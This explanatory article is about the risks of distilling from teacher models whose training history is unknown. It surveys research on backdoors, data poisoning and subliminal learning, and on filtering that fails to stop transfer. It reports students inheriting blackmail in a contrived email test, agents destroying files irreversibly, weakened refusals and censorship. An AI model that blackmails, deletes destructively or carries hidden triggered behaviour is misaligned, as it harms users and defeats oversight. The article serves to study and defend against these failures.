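# Deciding whether to distil from a teacher model whose training history is unknown

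## What is a developer trusting when it distils from another model?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In language modelling, both usually begin as base models, which are networks pretrained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Distillation is a common form of the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant or a coding agent. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes three uses for it: moving a large model's abilities into a smaller one, combining several specialist models, and teaching behaviour that at first required extra text in the prompt.

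A developer that distils from a teacher model copies behaviour that someone else may have trained, often knowing only part of the teacher's training history. The developer has to decide how much of that history it needs to know before it can safely use the teacher.

### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program picks one. In sequence distillation, the teacher generates text this way and the student trains only on the picked tokens. In logit distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which it computes from raw scores called logits. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) traces logit distillation to Hinton and colleagues (2015) and sequence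 distillation to Kim and Rush (2016).

Suppose a model is completing a line of Python that fetches a web page, and the next token names an optional setting. To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three tokens are possible: "timeout", which limits how long the program waits; "headers", which attaches extra information to the request; and "verify", which often appears when a programmer wants to switch off the check on a site's security certificate. The probabilities in this example are invented.

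| Next token | Teacher | Student before training |
|---|---|---|
| timeout | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| headers | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| verify | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Under sequence distillation, the student receives one sampled token, most likely "timeout". If that token is "timeout", the student's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is −ln(0.40), or about 0.916. The update raises the student's probability for "timeout" and lowers its probabilities for "headers" and "verify". That single example doesn't show how the teacher divided the remaining 30% between those two. The student can learn this only from many samples at similar points in other programs, about one in twenty of which will contain "verify".

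Under logit distillation the loss is a sum over the whole vocabulary:

loss = −Σ q(a) ln p(a)

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's, so the two models need a shared vocabulary. In the example the loss is 0.951. Song and Zheng show that this loss is the sum of two parts. The teacher's entropy, which measures how spread out its probabilities are, contributes 0.746, and the student cannot change it. The other 0.205 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. Training can bring the divergence to zero only by making the two columns equal, including the 5% on "verify". The student can therefore pick up a slight tendency to switch off a security check at a line where no such code appears in the training text.

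Developers also choose which model writes the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a response and the teacher scores each token, so the student gets guidance on the mistakes it makes. A teacher's own solution is of little help to a student that has already made a mistake in the second step.

### Why developers distil

Several current models come from this kind of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged more than ten of these teachers into one student by on-policy logit distillation. This step entirely replaced a stage of mixed reinforcement learning in the company's earlier pipeline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar merger of two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.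 *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Mansurov and colleagues name some slightly older families: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and the small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

DeepSeek trained its own specialists, so it had direct access to much of their history. Smaller developers more often use an outside teacher, mainly to save money. The usual alternative for a coding agent is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for solving them. That requires isolated environments for running code and a distributed system to coordinate the attempts with the training. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) started work on *SERA* with a team of three and 32 graphics processors. They trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent on a teacher's recorded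 work for about $2,000, and they estimate that their method matches the performance of an earlier reinforcement-learning system at one twenty-sixth of the cost. They also concede that a teacher's ability largely limits the student's, which gives a developer a reason to look for a strong teacher even if it is poorly documented.

### What a developer may not know

A model's training history is everything that shaped its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its provenance is where it came from and how anyone can tell. A provenance record is a document or signed file that describes part of the training history. Four parts of that history can be missing, and a record that covers one may not help with the others.

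A developer may not know which weights the teacher started from. In March 2026 the software company Cursor launched a coding model, Composer 2, without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees with the discovery. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computation. Anyone who had distilled from Composer 2 in its first days would have unknowingly used a descendant of Kimi as the teacher.

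Training data is usually the largest gap in a model's documentation. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the pretraining documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. Of the 27 releases that offered weights but little else, 23 met the requirement on the size of the training data, but only five adequately explained how the model's developer had acquired it, and none gave a sufficient breakdown by subject area.

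Other models can also affect a model's training, whether as teachers or in other roles. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) counts as a direct dependency any earlier model or dataset that affects the new model's training. This includes models that generated or rewrote training text, filters that decided which pages to keep, and software that extracted text from scanned documents. It also includes whatever was used to train those tools. The recovered chains run up to eight steps, and the models' developers didn't know about some of the links. The count is a lower bound because it relies only on official public documents.

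Finally, someone may have changed the weights after the main training ended. Many such changes are routine. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists a compressed version of the 31-billion-parameter model that takes up 19.2 gigabytes of memory instead of 64. Outsiders also fine-tune, merge and re-upload popular open models. A developer who downloads such a copy may have full documentation for the original model but none for the changes made to it.

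### Unnoticed flaws and deliberate ones

An honest developer can release a flawed teacher without noticing. For example, a teacher's test scores can be inflated because test questions got into its training data. To study this flaw, Mansurov and colleagues deliberately trained a small Qwen model on questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, had it answer everyday instructions, and trained an even smaller model on those answers. This student scored 31.3% on GPQA's hardest subset, against 26.3% for a student whose teacher had not seen the questions. The subset has 198 questions, so the gap is only ten questions, and a single comparison of that size is weak evidence. It still illustrates the difficulty, because the student's developer would see a better score and training data with no test questions in it. The link between the data and what the student learns can be even harder to see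 in subliminal learning, where a student acquires a teacher's trait (a behavioural tendency such as a preference or a bias) from data that seems unrelated to it.

Tampering means that someone introduced a flaw deliberately. Poisoning means adding data to a training set to give the trained model a hidden behaviour. Often this is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A supplier of training data or a stranger who re-uploads altered weights could tamper with a teacher without working for its developer, so an honest company can publish or pass on a teacher that somebody else has corrupted.

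A developer can rely less on a provenance record if someone may have tampered with the teacher. When everyone involved is honest, the main worry is what the record leaves out, and a longer record is generally better. A tampered model's record may be false, or its author may have written it in good faith without knowing of the attack. Ordinary testing is also much less useful, because an attacker can choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to type.

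The choice of channel also matters here. In another experiment, Mansurov and colleagues gave a four-billion-parameter Gemma model a backdoor that made it refuse every request containing the trigger. They then distilled it into a student of the same size, on data with no examples of the triggered refusal. After sequence distillation on everyday instructions, the student refused 1.5% of triggered requests, the same rate as before training. After logit distillation on the same instructions, it refused 85.5%. Logit distillation produced a rate of only 19% in their smallest Qwen student. They tested one kind of backdoor in small models, so neither figure is a safe estimate for a different teacher, but the results show that evidence about one channel may not hold for the other.

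### Three kinds of teacher

Adhikesaven and colleagues classify model developers as fully closed, partially open or fully open. For someone choosing a teacher, these groups differ in what they make available to examine.

| | Closed model behind an API | Open weights, short report | Released with data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next-token probabilities | Often not | Yes | Yes |
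| A copy that cannot change | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Brief description | Yes |
| Training code | No | Rarely | Yes |

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's program send text to a model on the provider's servers. Many closed-model APIs do not expose logits (*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, 2026), which leaves sequence distillation as the only option. The provider may also hide the model's reasoning and return only a final answer. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) works around this by having the teacher write a brief solution and then expand it, so that the student learns from the visible text alone. The paper also records the version of each teacher endpoint and the dates of the queries. This is sensible with any API, because a provider can replace the model behind a product name, and a developer may then have data from two teachers while believing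 it used one.

Gemma 4 has open weights but a short report. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the pretraining data in a sentence or so, as a diverse collection of web documents, code, images and audio that ends in January 2025. It calls the training recipe similar to Gemma 3's and refers readers to that model for the method. In the *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, Google states that its Gemini 3 models generated synthetic data for Gemma 4, and that fine-tuned versions of unnamed internal models may have done so too. The summary does not name any datasets. A developer that distils from Gemma 4 is therefore also relying on Gemini 3, which is a closed model. However, the developer has a fixed copy of Gemma 4 that it can test without limit, and it can see every output probability.

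A developer can check much of the third kind of teacher's history for itself. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss model, comes with its training code, all of its training datasets, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) for each stage of training after the base model. If the finished model shows an odd behaviour, a developer can run the earlier checkpoints to find the stage at which it first appeared.

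Islam and Zaman found that releases with substantial data and code met 16.07 of the 24 requirements on average, while those with open weights alone met 5.19. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, because releasing data and code counts towards both the category and the score. No release met all 24. The audit stopped at pretraining, so even a high score doesn't show what happened in later training, where much distillation takes place. An open model can also have ancestors that are less open. Adhikesaven and colleagues report that Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), learned partly from text generated by Qwen3 32B, whose developer they class as only partially open.

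### A company that needs a coding assistant

A hypothetical company of sixty people sells billing software to medical clinics and wants a small coding assistant that knows its private codebase and runs on its own machines. The assistant will read files, edit code and run commands, so a bad habit could affect software that handles patients' payments.

The company plans to follow the method of Shen and colleagues. The teacher starts from a randomly chosen function in the codebase, with a vague instruction to fix something there, then makes a change and writes a description of it. In a second attempt, the teacher is given only the description and tries to reproduce the original change. A program measures what fraction of the original's lines reappear, and the company can keep the attempts that score above some threshold, such as one half. About 8,000 examples were enough to specialise a student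 to one codebase, at a cost of $1,300. According to Ai2's *Open Coding Agents*, the resulting 32-billion-parameter student can surpass its 110-billion-parameter teacher on particular codebases. Checking for matching lines keeps the pipeline cheap, but it compares the teacher's output only with its own earlier output, so an insecure coding pattern that appears in both attempts would pass.

The company has three candidates. One is a leading closed model, probably the best of the three at programming, but using it would mean sending private code to the provider. Another is an open-weight model with a report about as short as Gemma 4's. For its student, the company has already picked a smaller model from the same family, so the two share a vocabulary and logit distillation would be straightforward. They may also share some training history, but the company can't tell from the report.

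The remaining candidate comes with its data and code, but might be less capable. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that its 32-billion-parameter base model comes within a few points of strong open-weight models on mathematics and code. That comparison is a year old and concerns base models, so it is only a rough guide to how today's coding agents would compare. A weaker teacher is also not always worse for the student. Song and Zheng cite experiments in which improving the teacher helped a student of fixed size and training budget up to a point, then made the student worse. Those experiments concerned pretraining, not coding agents.

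At these prices the company could train students from more than one candidate teacher and compare the results. Its coding tests would show which student writes better code, but they would not expose a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger.

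## What can a student inherit from a teacher built on the same base model?

Subliminal learning means a developer can't judge a teacher just by reading what it wrote. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025). In their main experiment, they made a teacher by giving a copy of a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before every conversation) that said it loved owls. They then asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) prints a similar request, which gives the teacher six numbers and asks for up to ten more, with at most three digits each and no other text. Cloud and colleagues discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so only numbers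 and punctuation remained. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the owl instruction, on these lists and asked it questions such as what its favourite animal was.

The student chose owls much more often than the original model did. A second student, trained on numbers from the original model with no instruction, controlled for the effect of training on number lists in general. The researchers got similar results with other animals, with trees, and with teachers that wrote code or worked through maths problems.

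Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report a replication with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Before training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher that favoured wolves, it named them in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt in both training and testing, and in up to 97.9% with a different prompt in both. The inherited preference can also affect images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used such a student to interpret the prompts for an image generator, and the generator drew the student's favoured animal more often.

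The same method that transmitted a liking for owls also transmitted misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that a model's developer did not intend. In one version, the students became misaligned even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In another, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the solutions that were correct and showed no misalignment. A student trained on these solutions still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while students of aligned teachers did not.

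The researchers searched the data for the traits by reading many examples and asking language models to classify them. They also put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the traits. None of these methods reliably detected them.

Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student had different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5, and transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, which the researchers attribute to OpenAI probably having trained both from the same checkpoint. The failures suggest that the pattern in the numbers is specific to one set of weights, because any capable model should have been able to learn a general meaning.

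### Why one training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about shared starting weights. The version here uses squared error and follows Zhang and Chen's derivation in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026).

Let θ0 be the starting weights that both models share. Training has moved the teacher to θ0 + Δ, where Δ lists the change in every weight. Let z(θ) be the model's numerical outputs on the distillation inputs, and let J be their Jacobian at θ0. This is a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry measures how fast that output changes with that weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately

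z(θ0 + Δ) − z(θ0) ≈ JΔ

The student trains to reduce the loss ½‖z(θ) − z(θ0 + Δ)‖². At θ0 the gradient of this loss is approximately −JᵀJΔ. Gradient descent moves the weights in the opposite direction, so one small step of size α changes the student's weights by

δ = αJᵀJΔ

The inner product of δ and Δ shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

Δ·δ = αΔᵀJᵀJΔ = α‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length is never negative, the student moves at least partly towards the teacher unless JΔ is zero. In that case, the teacher's change has no first-order effect on these outputs and the student doesn't move.

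This argument applies whatever the inputs are about, so they could be lists of numbers or random noise. But it requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If the student had started from unrelated weights, most of the differences between the two models would have nothing to do with the trait, and the gap would be far too large for the approximation to hold.

A made-up model with two weights and one output illustrates the step. Let J = (2, −1), Δ = (1, 1) and α = 0.1. Then JΔ = 1, and the student moves by (0.2, −0.1). The inner product of this move with Δ is 0.1, so the student has moved closer to the teacher overall, although its second weight moved in the opposite direction to the teacher's. If the teacher had moved by (1, 2) instead, JΔ would be zero and the student would not move at all.

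*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) gives a corresponding formula for logit distillation. It has an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but the matrix can't make the inner product negative. In sequence distillation, the student's steps follow this direction only on average, because the tokens are sampled.

### From one step to a full training run

The theorem is about weights, and a trait may depend on some weights much more than others. In the example, a trait that depended only on the second weight would have become weaker. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, connect weights to behaviour in an idealised case where the teacher also took just one training step. To first order, the student's step then can't make the student worse at what the teacher learned. This guarantee no longer holds over many steps, although part of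 the alignment persists.

The theorem doesn't cover the student's later steps either. Each one starts from new weights with a different Jacobian, as Zhang and Chen point out, so a student that first moves towards the teacher may not keep doing so. Madl notes that the theorem establishes whether transfer can happen, but not how much.

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a whole training run in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to recognise digits using the first ten. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher, but trained only to copy the three spare outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average across 100 runs, where guessing would give about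 10%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's update with the update that would have directly improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. When they removed the shared component, accuracy dropped to 10%, although the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, a very weak but persistent alignment was enough to transfer digit recognition.

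An experiment by Zhang and Chen shows the opposite limit. They trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' digit outputs on pictures of digits. Students with a narrow, simple network picked up 41% of the teacher's confusion on average. Students with a convolutional network, a type designed for images, picked up almost none. The convolutional result is close to the case where JΔ is zero, because the teacher's flaw left almost no trace in the outputs the student copied.

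### How much of a weakened safeguard passes on

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (June 2026), Konig, Kazmi and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's weakness a student inherits. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which normally refuse most harmful requests. They weakened the teacher's refusals with a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in a chosen direction. At each of five steering strengths, the teacher answered harmless requests, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the same model on those answers, so each student shared its teacher's base model.

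GPT-4.1 then judged whether each model's responses to 100 harmful requests were unsafe. The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's rate of unsafe responses relative to a control student, divided by the teacher's increase relative to the same model without steering. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the teacher's change, and 1 means that it inherited all of it.

| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Qwen2.5 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 student | Llama-2 ratio | Qwen2.5 ratio |
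|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The table omits a strength of −0.05, at which the teachers barely changed and the ratio means little. Llama-2 students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, whereas Qwen2.5 students inherited about a third of the damage from a moderately weakened teacher. A developer can't assume that a ratio measured in one model family will hold in another.

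The exact ratios are uncertain because Konig and colleagues trained only one student per setting and tested it on only 100 requests. They also didn't compare the refusal vector with a random one, so some of the students' loss of caution could be general damage from training on a disturbed model's text. A teacher with weaker refusals may also answer ordinary requests in a more compliant tone, which a student could learn by ordinary imitation.

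### Agents that delete too readily

The closest evidence for a coding assistant that edits files and runs commands comes from Dang, Xie and Younis's *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (April 2026, since revised). They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks such as reading files. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a related word, such as "delete" or "prune". They trained the student, another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, on the remaining plans.

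The test tasks were ambiguous, such as dealing with a suspicious file, and offered both destructive and reversible tools. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

Part of this increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A control student, whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks, also took a destructive action first in 16.4% of trials. Dang and colleagues think that training on short plans taught the students to commit to an action at once, sometimes a destructive one. A better control was a student whose teacher had trained on the same 150 tasks with every destructive tool swapped for a reversible one. That student took a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials.

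The agents were then allowed to investigate before acting, and their commands were carried out in a simulated environment. The biased teacher's student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible-tool teacher. This is the stronger result, because the control students began with a destructive action about as often as the original model did.

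Dang and colleagues also tested pairs that did not share a base. In the single-step test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher raised the rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student by 13.0 points, and the reverse pairing gave 14.8. Two copies of the smaller model gave only 7.1, so a shared base did not always mean more transfer. However, the random-task control rose by 15.2 points without a destructive teacher, so the single-step gains between different sizes are weak evidence of transfer. When the agents could investigate first, the smaller student of the larger teacher still began with a destructive action 18.9 points more often than its own baseline, so some transfer between different sizes in one family seems to occur.

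In tests, a teacher that had learned to destroy things mainly when a trigger phrase was present did not pass this habit on to its students. The teacher's training had been weaker, though, so a more thoroughly trained teacher might pass it on.

### What carries the trait?

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which partly answer different questions. Schrodi and colleagues found that the signal is concentrated in a small share of the text's tokens, called divergence tokens, where teachers with different biases would choose different tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these tokens from training eliminated the effect.

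The signal may not always be so concentrated. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher and trained a small Llama model on numbers from a random-number generator. They estimated how far each number would push the model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal, and excluded the 27% that pushed hardest the other way. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. When they ranked the numbers by this estimate and excluded one tenth at a time, the effect changed steadily from one end of the ranking to the other, so a few special tokens can't have caused all of it. The effective numbers also differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. The work is preliminary, but it fits the finding that these patterns are specific to particular weights.

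In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how an instruction to love cats shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training on numbers the teacher wrote shifted the student's. The two shifts pointed in similar directions. When they removed the teacher's shift while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred, even though the instruction was still there. Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of its new preference for cats.

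Blank and colleagues' account explains how training on numbers could give a student a liking for cats. Adding a vector to a model's activations makes it talk more about cats, but also has arbitrary side effects on the numbers it writes. Filtering removes the talk of cats but not the side effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce those side effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference. In a different model, the same numbers would not correspond to that vector. The account also helps predict which traits transfer. Across 16 animals, instructions whose vectors could not shift the original model's preferences mostly failed to transfer. But the vector didn't account for the whole effect, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that it does.

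Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether the link between animals and numbers depends on meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, random noise in the weights should weaken transfer. They added noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests arbitrary connections carry much of the signal.

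This agrees with the arbitrary side effects in the steering-vector account, but Hadley and Gultepe disagree with another part of it. In their experiments, students imitated a steering vector only when the researchers had used one to create the teacher's bias, and showed no such vector when the teacher had been given an instruction instead. They may have been looking for the wrong vector, because they measured it by asking the model about each animal, whereas Blank and colleagues compared activations with and without the instruction. Their second test, which is harder to dismiss, trained a steering vector directly on the numbers from an instructed teacher, and the vector failed to learn the preference. The steering-vector account therefore has good support in the models that Blank and colleagues studied, but may not apply to others.

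Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the effect's practical importance. Most of these experiments used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Transfer was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights. Transfer also depended on context, as the Qwen student that named wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% without the system prompt used in its training.

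However, training all the weights doesn't reliably prevent transfer. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports transfer under full training in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The dependence on context also makes testing harder, because a developer could miss an inherited trait by testing the student with one system prompt and deploying it with another.

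### Why the teacher's lineage matters

Tang and colleagues also measured how transfer weakens when teacher and student are less closely related. They used versions of Pythia-160M that differ in their random weights before pretraining, the order of their pretraining data, or both. The students trained on numbers from teachers with an animal preference. The table shows the share of students that ended with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median gain among those students.

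| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model, and weaker transfer can occur even between model families. But the same teacher can be a much greater risk to one student than to another, and a developer can't tell which case applies from the teacher's text alone. If a developer had distilled from Composer 2 into Kimi K2.5 before Cursor acknowledged that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, it would have believed the teacher and student were unrelated unless it had tested for common ancestry.

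Knowing a teacher's base model and test results is not enough to predict what a student will inherit, because details of the teacher's training data can also matter. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears, using documents that described bears as people's favourite animal. Moving that statement from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced the bias its student acquired through logit distillation.

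The billing company's open-weight candidate is larger than its chosen student from the same family, so the two can't have identical weights. This probably lowers the risk of subliminal transfer, although the agent experiments suggest that it doesn't remove it. Logit distillation could raise the risk again, because Tang and colleagues found that preferences transferred with less training through logits than through sampled numbers. A student from an unrelated family would probably reduce the risk further, but the company would have to give up straightforward logit distillation or find a way to match two different vocabularies.

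## What passes between different model families, and does filtering stop it?

Subliminal transfer is usually weaker when the student comes from a different family than the teacher, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that it remains weaker even when researchers choose training examples to suit the student. But some features of a teacher's text, such as an irritable tone or a habit of avoiding a political subject, don't depend on any particular set of weights, so a student from any family can learn them by ordinary imitation.

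As a precaution, developers usually filter out the teacher's answers that show an unwanted behaviour, often using another language model as the judge. In several experiments from 2026, students acquired the behaviour anyway.

### Gemini trained on other models' answers

In June 2026 Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team published an informal study of why filtering so often fails in supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to imitate written answers. The team measured three traits in Gemini 3 Flash. Negative emotion is how upset the model sounds, scored from 0 to 10, when a tester repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. Date confusion is how often the model expresses doubt that the year is 2026 when it summarises documents from that year. For blackmail, the team used a contrived test in which an AI agent reading a company's email can use an affair as leverage.

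The researchers collected four sets of answers to 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. One set was Olmo's original training answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other sets. The researchers then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set separately. Every run used the same prompts and starting weights, so any large difference between the students had to come from the answers.

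The student showed date confusion and committed blackmail after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did neither after training on Olmo's. For students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers, the rates of both behaviours also roughly followed their teachers'. However, students were less confused about the date than their teachers and more prone to blackmail.

A model might also avoid blackmail because it is too weak to notice the opportunity. This probably explains why Olmo 3 doesn't blackmail, but it doesn't fully explain the behaviour of the Gemini student trained on Olmo's answers. That student noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but it was also the least likely to use blackmail when it noticed.

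Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and it made little difference which model answered them. The team suspects that something in Gemini's usual prompts, or in the answers to them, produces this trait.

The team counts these results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. But both are Gemini models from the same company, and outsiders can't tell how much training history they share. The Kimi and GLM runs show that the choice of teacher matters, but a clean test of transfer between families needs a teacher with a strong trait and an unrelated student without it.

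### Deleting an answer and replacing it

The team also looked for the prompts responsible for each trait. For date confusion, it marked the 734 prompts where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where either model's answer involved role-play. It then trained new students on different mixtures, and the outcome was the same for both traits.

| Answers to the marked prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
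|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

Replacing the answers to 5–7% of the prompts removed the trait, while deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Deletion leaves the student with no example of how to respond to such prompts, so it has to generalise from the remaining answers, which all come from a teacher with the trait. A replacement shows it a different way to respond. The researchers don't know whether the student generalises from faint versions of the behaviour or infers a whole character that fits everything it has read.

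The role-play result also shows why it is hard to find the answers that a filter should remove. The team thinks that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that the student inherits this readiness. A filter that searched for threats or coercion would probably miss an answer in which the model plays a ship's captain.

Other mixtures suggest that blackmail depends less on one kind of prompt than date confusion does. When the team mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, but fewer of Gemini's answers seemed to be enough to raise blackmail. Almost every subset the team tried affected blackmail. In one run, Gemini's answers to 89 prompts that one of the models had refused, less than 1% of the data, were enough to increase it. A developer who replaced the role-play answers in a different dataset might find that other answers still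 taught the student to blackmail.

### A replication with unrelated open models

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) credits Arthur Conmy with showing that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can all pass between open models. Conmy used 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo source and paired each teacher with students from other families, which largely rules out subliminal learning.

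For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run when the test gave the agent goals that conflicted with the company's. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been trained for chat. It blackmailed in 7 of 150 test runs (5%) before distillation and 116 of 450 (26%) afterwards, with rates between 21% and 31% across three training runs. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts did not change the rate. Replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails, cut it to 8.7%.

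The censorship experiment used Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B as the student. The test had 90 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, and measured the share of documented facts that a model actively denied. Qwen denied about 44%. Before training the student on 20,000 answers, Conmy deleted those that a classifier marked as sensitive to China, but there were only four. The student still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China to the training data. The student's denial rate rose to 48% when Qwen answered them and fell to around 5% when the more honest Gemma 3 27B did.

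| Behaviour | Student before distillation | After deleting the relevant answers | After supplying another model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail (Nemotron) | 4.7% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| Denying facts about China (Llama) | about 1% | about 35% | about 5% |

Neither repair was complete. Nemotron still blackmailed about four times as often as the Qwen model that wrote its replacement answers. The censorship repair also required someone to know about the problem and write hundreds of prompts about it.

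Blackmail didn't pass to every student. When Conmy trained the base version of Qwen3.5-9B on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed in at most 1% of runs. Llama 3.2 3B reached at most 3%, but that is weak evidence because nearly half of its responses broke down into gibberish. Qwen's result is stronger evidence because it engaged with the scenario. In one run, it set aside the emails about the affair as personal and instead warned a colleague about the company's strategy. Conmy considered whether Nemotron's chat training had made it better at using the email tool, but both students used the tool inconsistently, so the difference remains unexplained.

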